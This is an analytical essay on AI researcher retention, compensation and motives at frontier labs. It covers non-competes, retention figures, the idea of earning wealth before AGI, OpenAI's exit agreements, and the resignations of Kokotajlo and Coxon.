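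Influence over what a lab builds matters too. Shazeer left Google the first time because it would not push ahead with a chatbot. At Thinking Machines, Kahn and Goldman's source described frustration over its unclear product direction, though the company had reportedly dealt with this by January. Zoph, Metz and a third colleague, Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI under Simo, on the product side, rather than under its head of research, which may mean they wanted to build products.

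At Google DeepMind the complaint was the opposite. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Scientists who want credit for their discoveries lose out under such rules, and a pay rise does not make up for that. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, rich offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed.

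Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) adds that researchers also consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic the same week as Shazeer's announcement. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed, so one person's move can change where others want to work.

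### Non-competes and counter-offers

London-based DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete terms of six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salary but do no work. English courts will enforce such a term if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate interest, so DeepMind can enforce non-competes in Britain that the Californian labs mostly could not enforce at home.

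The researcher's main loss is time. Her knowledge goes out of date quickly, and her new employer's stock may rise while she waits. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $350 billion in February 2026. Ignoring dilution, someone who had to wait those eleven months would have received less than a fifth as many shares for a grant of the same dollar value.

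Labs that cannot forbid researchers from leaving can offer them more money to stay. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to researchers who were considering joining Safe Superintelligence. Companies can also sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios. Such a suit does not stop people from changing jobs, but the threat of one may make a competitor more careful about whom it hires.

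### What the retention figures measure

Famous departures are weak evidence of how many people leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention at the main labs in May 2025, before Meta's recruiting drive. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that SignalFire counted how many people hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year.

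In August 2026 the British research company Zeki Data published a different measure, the number of people who join a lab for each one who leaves. Nolan reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
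|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

A fast-growing lab does well on Zeki's measure however many people it loses. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and each lose 100. One grows by 27 per cent, so it must hire 370 people, and its ratio is 3.7. The other grows by 152 per cent, so it must hire 1,620, and its ratio is 16.2. In general,

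arrivals per departure = 1 + (growth rate ÷ departure rate),

with both rates as a share of the staff at the start of the year.

Used in reverse, the formula implies that about 7 per cent of Anthropic's starting staff left in a year, given its ratio of 22 and growth of 152 per cent. OpenAI's figures imply about 21 per cent. Both estimates are rough, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios cover only 2025. They also make retention at both labs look better than it is, because many of the staff are new and few people leave a job in their first months. Still, even with growth accounted for, Anthropic's retention is clearly better than OpenAI's.

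SignalFire's figures are similar. Two-year retention of 80 per cent at Anthropic and 67 per cent at OpenAI means losing about 11 and 18 per cent of people a year. This method avoids the problem of growth, but Anthropic was small in early 2023. If it hired 150 people then, its lead would be three people over DeepMind and about 20 over OpenAI. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that the short histories and small staffs of Anthropic and OpenAI made their retention hard to assess.

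DeepMind's ratio of joiners to leavers has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners, so their share of the staff is shrinking. Nolan reports this as a net loss, but their number is still growing, because at two joiners per leaver DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

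### Why Anthropic loses so few people

Anthropic's leaders say people stayed because they believed in the company's mission to develop AI safely. The rise in its stock is another possible explanation. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a third, that Anthropic's shares were hard to sell. He joined Anthropic himself in 2026 (gentic.news, 2026), so this evidently did not deter him.

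If hard-to-sell shares stop people from leaving, options are the most likely reason, since a former employee keeps the shares she already owns. Someone who leaves usually has a limited time, often 90 days, to exercise her vested options or lose them. At Anthropic's average strike price of $2.91, exercising 100,000 options would cost her $291,000. At the last private share price of $59, she would also have a paper gain of $5.6 million, and the tax on it could run to millions. If she could not sell any shares to pay the bill, she might have to stay. Some companies give leavers several years to exercise, which would remove most of this pressure.

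OpenAI's stock also rose steeply, and until mid-2024 its rules made selling harder for people who left. If either of these explained why people stay at Anthropic, it should have kept people at OpenAI too, but only 67 per cent stayed there for two years. The comparison suggests that people stay at Anthropic for its mission, or at least for something about working there. SignalFire reports that Anthropic's employees value open debate and researchers' autonomy. But OpenAI's figure also covers the turmoil of November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back, so some of the gap may come from people whom OpenAI drove away.

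Staff sold fewer shares in the spring 2026 tender offer than investors wanted to buy. This is evidence against Karpathy's explanation, at least for that year, though some staff may have been waiting for the IPO.

The rise in Anthropic's stock probably matters more now than it did in 2025. SignalFire's figures predate most of that rise, and most of Anthropic's staff have joined since. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reports that Dario Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. The belief in the mission that kept early employees may be less common among later ones.

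### What the months after the IPO could reveal

If people stayed because their shares were hard to sell, departures should rise as the lock-up ends, in early 2027 and again around mid-May. They should rise most among people hired in 2023 and 2024, who can use the proceeds from selling shares to exercise their options. If people stayed because the share price was rising, departures should depend on how the price moves next. A fall would give people hired in 2026 in particular less reason to stay, because most of their stock has yet to vest.

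Belief in the mission predicts little change in either case, but it is the hardest of the three explanations to test. Someone who joined Anthropic to make AI safer might decide, once she is rich, that she can do more by funding research elsewhere. Where people go would therefore be more informative than how many leave. A researcher who sells her stock and joins a competitor for higher pay is stronger evidence against this explanation than one who starts a charity.

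Any rise in departures also has to stand out from ordinary turnover. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so losing 7 to 11 per cent a year would mean 30 to 50 departures a month. Several well-known researchers could leave in the spring of 2027 without any change in the overall rate.

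## Whether researchers take lab jobs to secure wealth before AGI

On 3 August 2026 Axios cited an unnamed source who said Dario Amodei was concerned that new recruits were joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later Axios' *Scoop* described a job interview question related to that concern. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero.

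The question comes up in a "culture interview" that every candidate has with an Anthropic employee. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may be why some applicants remember being asked about a stock crash and others only about a trade-off between safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was added later. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for discussing employers, show that candidates were getting it by 2025.

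Blind also has the fullest account of a candidate's answer. The candidate admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and said they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

Amodei's reported worry drew ridicule. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* quotes replies such as "Local man discovers economy". It also includes a more serious objection from the engineer Gergely Orosz, who found the complaint strange coming from the lab that reportedly pays the most.

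Orosz has a point, but Amodei's position is at least consistent. High pay attracts people who care mostly about money as well as people who would have come for less, and Anthropic could not cut it without losing some of both to competitors. Anthropic also has a practical reason to ask. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company would stop building AI if it came to believe AI could not be built safely (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). If he means it, he needs employees who would accept that decision, and several thousand people with most of their wealth in Anthropic stock could make it very hard to carry out.

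### What a rehearsed answer can reveal

Candidates can prepare for the question now that it is public. Some already pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. That is just over 1 per cent of $350,000, the lowest base salary Anthropic advertises for a staff software engineer.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 candidates care mainly about the mission and 40 mainly about money, and that 57 of the 60 give the answer the interviewer hopes for. If the question surprises candidates, perhaps 16 of the 40 also give that answer, so 78 per cent of the 73 who pass care mainly about the mission. If coaching raises the 16 to 32, that share drops to 64 per cent, only slightly above the 60 per cent Anthropic would get without asking the question.

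The question's wording is also a problem because it asks how someone would *feel*, and a person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still think the company was right to give it up. The candidate on Blind may have felt this way. An interviewer who marks candidates down for admitting this ordinary reaction rewards those who hide it.

A candidate who owns no Anthropic stock also gives up nothing by saying she would not mind losing it, so her answer is not a costly signal, an act that convinces others because the person performing it gives something up. Three years later she may own $20 million of the stock and feel differently. The question can still deter people who openly object to the idea, and everyone else learns from it that the company might one day make such a choice.

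### The argument for earning before AGI

A researcher could want money for the same reasons as anyone else. The more unusual motive is a belief that this is the last chance to earn it, which rests on four premises:

1. AI will soon do research work, so pay for human researchers will fall.
2. Ownership will keep its value when labour loses it.
3. Stock in a frontier lab is the best thing to own.
4. Property rights will survive the arrival of AGI.

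*Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) summarizes the argument for newcomers to AI safety. Its advice to people who care mostly about their own lives depends on which future they expect. "Unaligned" here means that an AGI's goals do not match people's.

| Future | What happens | Mironov's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | AGI never arrives and life goes on much as now | None in particular |
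| Unaligned AGI | Everyone probably dies | Enjoy life and save only a little for retirement |
| AGI that serves everyone | There is plenty for all | Wait for it |
| AGI that serves an elite | Human labour is worth nothing and owners stay rich | Earn as much as possible now |

Only the last of these futures gives a special reason to build wealth quickly. Mironov adds that nobody knows which one is coming, so in practice people plan for a mix of them. A researcher who thought death and universal plenty were the most likely outcomes would have little reason to sacrifice her next few years for money.

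### Falling pay for research

Some researchers think they have limited time left to earn a premium for their skills, according to Axios. They worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. The labs are trying to automate this work. Lilian Weng's new job at OpenAI, for example, is to work on AI that improves AI.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months there, doubts that it will happen soon. He told Fortune that research is held back by the models' lack of "research taste", meaning that they are poor at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter (Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*). He thinks AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with proofs and programs. Ho has a financial interest in this view, since his new company sells labs training data for the judgement-heavy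 work that he says models cannot do. His claim is also about the models of mid-2026, and labs are spending heavily to fix the weakness he describes.

Even if AI takes over research, researchers' pay may rise before it falls. Suppose AI can do nine tenths of a researcher's work but a person must still choose the experiments. One researcher could then do as much as ten did before, and a lab might pay her far more than it does now. Her pay would collapse only when AI could choose the experiments too. Labs might also need far fewer such people, so most researchers could lose the chance to earn high pay early, while pay for the remaining few was still rising.

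### Owners and workers after AGI

Wages now go to the person who does the work. If an AI system does the work instead, the money goes to whoever controls the system. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds an economic model of how people would behave if they saw this coming. In the model AI replaces all human labour at an uncertain date, and each household then receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth on that date:

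household's AI labour = (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ ÷ (average of this quantity over all households).

The number λ sets how strongly a household's wealth affects the amount of AI labour it gets. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount, and at λ = 1 a household with 10 per cent more wealth gets 10 per cent more AI labour. If half the households in a society have 1.5 times the average wealth and the other half have 0.5 times, the richer half gets three times as much AI labour as the poorer half at λ = 1 and nine times as much at λ = 2.

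Each household therefore wants to be richer than the others when AI arrives, so they all save more. But if every household doubles its wealth, each one's share stays the same. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because everyone consumes less and nobody gains a larger share. Owning capital brings a claim on future AI labour, which lending money does not, so borrowers have to pay lenders higher interest. In the model's main scenarios with λ = 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition.

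Maresca assumes that wealth decides who controls AI labour and models what follows, but leaves open whether markets or politics would produce that rule. The model therefore gives no independent reason to believe that wealth will decide control. Governments could also give every citizen an equal claim, which would put λ close to 0.

Whether a larger stake matters also depends on what a researcher wants it for. Maresca assumes that productivity grows by 30 per cent a year once AI arrives. A holding that grew at that rate would double in under three years, and one worth $2 million would pass $6 million in a little over four. Even a modest stake would soon be enough for a researcher who wants to live comfortably. But her ability to get scarce things, such as land in a particular city or political influence, would depend on how her wealth compares with other people's, and a person who started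 with three times as much would stay three times as rich.

### Lab stock as the thing to own

Lab stock looks like good insurance against automation because its price should rise if AI takes over people's jobs and the lab collects the profits, but it is better insurance for a schoolteacher than for an AI researcher. If AI falls short of expectations, the teacher loses money on her shares but keeps her job, while the researcher may lose her savings and her high pay at the same time.

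The lab also has to keep the profits. Ho expects competition to force labs to spend more and more on each new model while cheaper competitors copy much of the improvement. He advised his former colleagues to sell whenever they could, because he thought a lab's valuation was unlikely to double after an IPO but might well halve. His warning is more credible because he would lose money if people believed it: he owns about $700,000 of OpenAI stock that he cannot sell until after its IPO and lock-up. OpenAI staff had a chance to sell within weeks, when the company bought $7 billion of their shares. Whether they were right to sell will depend on the price OpenAI fetches in 2027. Anthropic's shares have so far risen rather than fallen, closing at around $105 on 30 November, 26 per cent above the IPO price.

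For several years, OpenAI's profit units were a particularly poor way to prepare for AGI because a cap limited what they would pay if it arrived. OpenAI said that anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, and that it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe staff and investors. Under a tenfold cap, $1 million of units could never pay more than $10 million, even if AGI made the company a thousand times more valuable. The ordinary stock that replaced the units has no such cap.

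Until recently, working at a leading start-up lab was one of the few ways for someone without large investments to own part of it. Since 19 November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares, including people in other jobs who fear automation. The listing weakens the case for joining a lab to get access to its equity, but researchers still have the simpler reason that labs pay them so much of it.

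### Property rights after AGI

OpenAI has cast doubt on whether wealth will still matter after AGI. heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI warned investors on its website that they could lose all their money and might be better off viewing an investment as a donation. One reason it gave was that it is hard to predict what money will be for once AGI exists.

This text is weak evidence about the future. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against later complaints from investors, and OpenAI warns in the same notice that it may never make a profit. The wording also expresses uncertainty and does not predict that money will become worthless. The warning did not deter investors, as SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion when NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* repeated it.

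Elon Musk went further when he said that retirement savings "won't matter". A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima contrasted this with the $1 trillion pay package he had sought from Tesla. Musk has said that the package was about control of the company. If so, his two positions are compatible, because shares carry votes, which could matter even if money bought little.

Mironov mentions two objections to saving for a world run by owners of capital. A researcher's savings may be too small to matter beside the fortunes of that world, and her property rights may not last. An AI system that humans could not control would have no reason to respect share ownership, and neither would a government that had AI under its control. Even an elected government might heavily tax the few people who had grown rich while everyone else lost their jobs.

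All four premises have to hold for the argument to work as stated. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. But people insure against much less likely events, and a researcher gives up unusually little by taking a lab job as insurance, since it is likely to be her best-paid choice even if AGI never comes. That also makes the motive hard to detect, because she may take the same job whether she accepts the whole argument or has never heard of it.

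### How the length of the window changes the decision

A hypothetical doctoral student could start at a lab now for $2 million a year or first finish her degree, which would take two more years. The table excludes tax, her student stipend and changes in the share price, and it assumes she earns nothing after the period of high pay ends.

| | High pay lasts 20 years | High pay lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
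| Total if she starts now | $40 million | $6 million |
| Total if she waits two years | $36 million | $2 million |
| Share lost by waiting | 10 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Rise in pay that would make up for waiting | 11 per cent | 200 per cent |

Waiting costs her $4 million whether the window is long or short, but the loss matters much more when it is most of what she will ever earn. If her money is spread over the next 50 years without interest, waiting reduces it from $800,000 to $720,000 a year if the window is long, and from $120,000 to $40,000 a year if it is short.

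Waiting can mean a large loss even if the researcher isn't sure that the window is short. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it lasts three years and a 70 per cent chance that it lasts 20, and that equal percentage losses matter equally to her. Waiting is then as bad for her as a certain loss of about a third of her lifetime earnings, over three times what she would lose by waiting if she were sure of 20 years.

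With a short window, she should also prefer salary, an early bonus or stock that vests quickly to a larger grant that vests more slowly. If her job disappeared after three years, she would forfeit a quarter of a grant that vests evenly over four.

### What researchers say

The writer Jasmine Sun has come closest to asking researchers directly. She told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that she had held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs. She asked each of them how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare for the future, and almost none had any idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years.

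When Sun asked why they were building it anyway, they more often said they hoped for cures to disease and much cheaper goods. Others thought somebody would build AGI regardless, so they might as well help it go better. Sun describes securing "a stake in the future" as an additional reason. She has also talked to many young Silicon Valley workers who applied to a lab because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass", although she says the phrase is largely an edgy joke that most people don't take literally.

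This is good evidence that the motive exists, but it is of little use for estimating how common it is. Sun promised not to identify her subjects, so they had less reason than a job candidate to give an approved answer. But some were her friends, she has published no count of their answers, and she paraphrases their reasoning.

The people quoted by name are harder to use as evidence. The To Vima article quotes Sheridan Clayborne as saying, "This is the last chance to build generational wealth," but he worked among AI start-ups and was not a lab researcher. For *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Marketplace interviewed a student named Clymer, who believed that AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades. He saw no point in spending two more years on a diploma and wanted to work while the job still existed. He reasoned about time as the doctoral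 student above did, but he went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and spoke of preventing a catastrophe, so a belief that time is short doesn't always come with a wish to get rich.

Researchers who publicly explain why they changed jobs tend to cite their beliefs. After following many such moves, the reporter Hayden Field concluded that ideology and mission motivated these people more than money, partly because they weren't desperate for more of it (The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*). That is plausible for people who are already rich, but public explanations are a biased sample, since few people would announce that they had left for a bigger stock grant.

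There seems to be no published survey on whether frontier researchers are trying to earn money before AGI, and related surveys help little. In 2024 Moomoo, a share-trading platform, reported on a survey in which pay ranked seventh among AI workers' reasons for accepting a job. That survey covered AI workers in general and came before the largest offers. People may also rank pay low when all their offers pay well, because it does not help them choose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people with American doctorates in AI, and 48 per cent named future job opportunities as a top reason for studying in the United States. This is some evidence of ambition, but it does not show whether AGI influenced their plans. The nonprofit AIWI has run an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier labs, but it asked about barriers to raising concerns, not why people took the job.

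### What others report, and what researchers do

Axios' report of a narrowing window is less direct evidence of researchers' motives. It gives no number or names. It describes some researchers' expectation that their pay will fall, which may not be why they took their jobs.

Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to many newly rich technology workers, told Axios that her clients want to be sure they have "enough financial security". She said engineers with successful careers and a lot of equity ask her what would happen if that changed, and that this comes up more often than one might think. Her account is useful because her clients have little reason to impress her. But people who hire a financial adviser are likely to be those who worry about money, and their questions would also fit a fear of lay-offs or a fall in the stock market.

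The movement of researchers towards high pay is easier to document. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that as the pay premium for AI researchers rose, more of them went to large established companies. Those who left for industry published less and patented more. The economists see an early sign of the trend in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up from his university laboratory. Researchers were therefore moving to higher-paying jobs long before many people expected AGI within a few years, so the wish to secure wealth before AGI cannot be the whole explanation.

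Sun writes that a friend in Berkeley's AI doctoral programme told her about half of the friend's year had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs, and that students had chosen dissertation topics to suit the labs. Students would leave early if they expected only a short time to build wealth before AGI, but also if the last two years of a doctorate did little to raise their pay. Even with 20 good earning years ahead, a student would lose money by waiting two years for a rise of less than 11 per cent. Fast-growing stock gave the Berkeley students another reason to hurry.

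### Telling the motives apart

The table sets out what each motive would lead a researcher to do if it were her only one.

| Motive | When she can sell stock | When another lab offers more | Once she is rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth before AGI | Keeps it if she expects her lab to win, otherwise spreads the risk | Accepts, especially if the pay comes early | Stops when she feels safe, or carries on if relative wealth matters |
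| Mission | Sells or keeps it according to what she wants to fund | Refuses, unless she thinks the other lab will do more good | Does whatever work she thinks matters most |
| Status and ambition | Has no strong preference | Goes where she gets more computing power or influence | Carries on |
| An ordinary hope of profit from an IPO | Waits for the listing, then sells | Refuses until after the listing | Leaves when she has sold enough |

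Holding stock is the least informative behaviour. Anthropic's staff chose not to sell much of theirs in the spring of 2026. People who believed the company would win after AGI would do that, but so would any investor who expected the price to rise, whether or not they thought paid work would end.

Selling equity for cash is no clearer a sign of whether a researcher expects AGI soon. Someone who expected it soon but doubted that her own lab would win might sell all her equity and buy land and shares in electricity companies and chipmakers. Ho recommended selling for nearly the opposite reason, because he thought investors were counting too much on AI improving itself.

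Refusals of Meta's offers seem to fit commitment to a mission better than a wish to secure wealth. TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* reports that staff at Thinking Machines cited loyalty to their mission, a wish to shape their own company and doubts about using breakthroughs mainly to sell advertising. Several of the company's founders later left anyway. Still, someone determined to secure wealth within three years should have taken Meta's listed stock over shares in a young private company, so the refusals count against that motive for those people at that time. Some academics turn down lab jobs altogether. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as labs draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build.

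Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI is hard to explain by a need for financial security, since he had probably made at least $750 million two years earlier. Ambition is a better explanation. An executive recruiter told Axios that top researchers are motivated partly by money and by "some ego about changing the world". A researcher who thinks her work may decide which company first builds AGI might take the job even for a tenth of the pay.

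The wealth motive is most believable for people early in their careers, who have few savings and would lose most if AGI ended their chance to build wealth. It is least believable for famous researchers who are already rich, even though they get the largest offers. Most of Anthropic's staff fall between these groups. An ordinary wish to share in a very successful company explains their choices nearly as well as a fear of AGI would, and many probably feel both.

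Researchers' stated reasons are unlikely to show whether they took a job for the money, especially if a new employer has asked for those reasons. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to let the companies they turned down know. He says many joined for such reasons, and some no doubt did, but few people would tell a company they had rejected that they chose another for its faster-growing stock. A study would reveal more if it recorded researchers' AGI timelines before they chose between offers, then compared people with similar savings and options. If the wealth motive is strong, those who expect AGI within five years should leave their degrees sooner, save more of their pay and accept less total pay in return for faster vesting.

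## Resigning with equity at stake: Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon

Researchers' statements about their motives are more convincing when the researchers stand to lose money by making them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise it, even though he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, two months before any of his stock there would have vested.

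### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed OpenAI's terms for departing staff in a Vox article on 17 May 2024, and Willison (2024) reproduces the main passage. OpenAI asked people who left to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which required them not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

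Few employees had expected this. The paperwork they signed for their profit units when they joined said that OpenAI would cancel the units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release normally only waives legal claims, but Piper found that OpenAI's also contained the ban on criticism and a duty to keep the agreement secret. In two cases the offer expired after seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its tender offers, so even those who had signed had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

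Start-up employees usually think of vested equity as their own property. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that he had not known about the clause. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat of losing it could still keep former employees quiet.

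Four days later Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Gizmodo reports that other senior executives had also signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. A chief executive can sign a long document without reading every clause, so the signature does not prove that Altman knew about this power. Todor Markov, a former employee, later accused him in a court declaration of lying to staff about it. The declaration supported a brief that 12 former employees, including Kokotajlo, submitted in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he could have been prosecuted for a false declaration.

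### What Kokotajlo risked and what he kept

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, the question of how companies and governments should control AI. He resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He was still bound by the promise he had signed on joining to keep the company's secrets, but he refused to take on any further obligations when he left. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

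TIME puts the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value but thought it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first article. The day after executives faced questions about the contract at a staff meeting, the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. According to Quartz, it released former employees from their existing promises not to criticise OpenAI, unless the promise was mutual.

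The message covered people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo should have kept all his vested units without giving up his right to speak. He still lost his unvested units, as anyone who resigns does. When he refused in April, he did not know that OpenAI would give way in May, so his refusal shows what he was willing to give up. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from about $80 billion to more than $850 billion, so $2 million of units could have grown to as much as $21 million before dilution.

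The reversal also freed people who had signed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, wrote on X that month that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. His is the clearest case on record of equity keeping a researcher quiet. In June he and Kokotajlo joined other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in asking the labs, in an open letter, for a "right to warn" about AI's dangers. They argued that labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked them to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism of AI's risks, protect the anonymity of staff who raised concerns, and tolerate open criticism.

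### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios.

Revkin (2026) reprints the text in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. He did not think a private company should make that decision. He hoped the American labs would agree to slow down together,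 and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon was milder about Anthropic in interviews. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He did not think existing AI threatened civilisation, but he worried about what competition would lead a careful company to do later. He told Axios that a lab under pressure to race ends up having to "skip steps in the oversight process". He added that Anthropic's staff sometimes feared OpenAI and China excessively, which helped them justify pressing ahead.

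These statements are compatible if the irresponsible act is taking part in the race at all, as he seems to believe. A company can do every safety test it has promised and still be building something that nobody knows how to control. His warning about corner-cutting is a forecast and should not be counted as an accusation that Anthropic has broken its safety rules.

### What Coxon gave up

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that no stock vests there before six, so he left with none. He still owned OpenAI equity that he had earned before moving to Anthropic.

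The size of his Anthropic grant is private. One estimate valued the stock of other people hired in 2026 at $7.5 million to $15 million at the IPO price. If he had the same amount and it vested evenly over four years, then by staying until early November he would have vested six months' worth of stock, valued at about $0.9 million to $1.9 million before tax. At the last private price of $59 a share, that stock was worth $0.7 million to $1.3 million.

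The true amount could be higher or lower. As an experienced pretraining researcher, he may have joined at a senior level and received more stock than most recruits. But he joined in May, when the share price was probably higher than in January, so each dollar of his grant would have bought fewer shares.

The other seven eighths would have been worth another $6.6 million to $13.1 million at the IPO price, but he would have had to work until 2030 to receive all of it. The first eighth better measures his sacrifice, because he could have received it by waiting two more months to post the same warning, about a week and a half before the company's shares began trading.

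If Anthropic had dropped its vesting cliff, as OpenAI had, and the stock had vested monthly, Coxon would have left with a twelfth of his grant, worth $0.6 million to $1.25 million on the same assumptions.

### Losing earned stock and losing future stock

| | Kokotajlo at OpenAI | Coxon at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at risk | Vested | Unvested |
| What would cost him the stock | Refusing to promise silence | Leaving within six months |
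| Could he keep it by leaving quietly? | Yes | No |
| Approximate value | $2 million | $0.9 million to $1.9 million for the first six months (illustration) |
| Outcome | OpenAI said it would not cancel the units | He lost all of it |

Under OpenAI's agreement, two people who left on the same day with the same stock would have ended up with very different amounts of money if one promised not to criticize the company and the other refused. Anthropic's vesting rule applied whatever the reason for leaving, so Coxon would have lost the same stock if he had left to look after a sick parent and never mentioned AI again.

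The first kind of pressure is also worse for the public, because it falls on people who have left and would otherwise be the freest to talk. Under the OpenAI agreement the pressure never ended, since a former employee could lose her units for something she wrote ten years after leaving. Unvested stock no longer puts pressure on someone who has resigned, so after 8 September Anthropic had no more of Coxon's stock to withhold.

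Unvested stock can still keep people quiet while they are employed. A researcher who criticises her company might be dismissed and lose that stock. If the company's shares have risen steeply, she may have far more to lose than Kokotajlo did. She can escape the pressure by resigning and giving up pay she has not yet earned, whereas OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it in order to keep equity they already had.

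The two men's sacrifices were similar in dollars, but Coxon's was probably much easier to bear. The value of his OpenAI stock is unknown. If it was worth $5 million, losing the other $1.4 million reduced what he would have had by about 22 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for Kokotajlo.

### Why a sacrifice makes a warning more believable

People who say that AI could kill everyone are suspected of advertising it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes critics who think the labs exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

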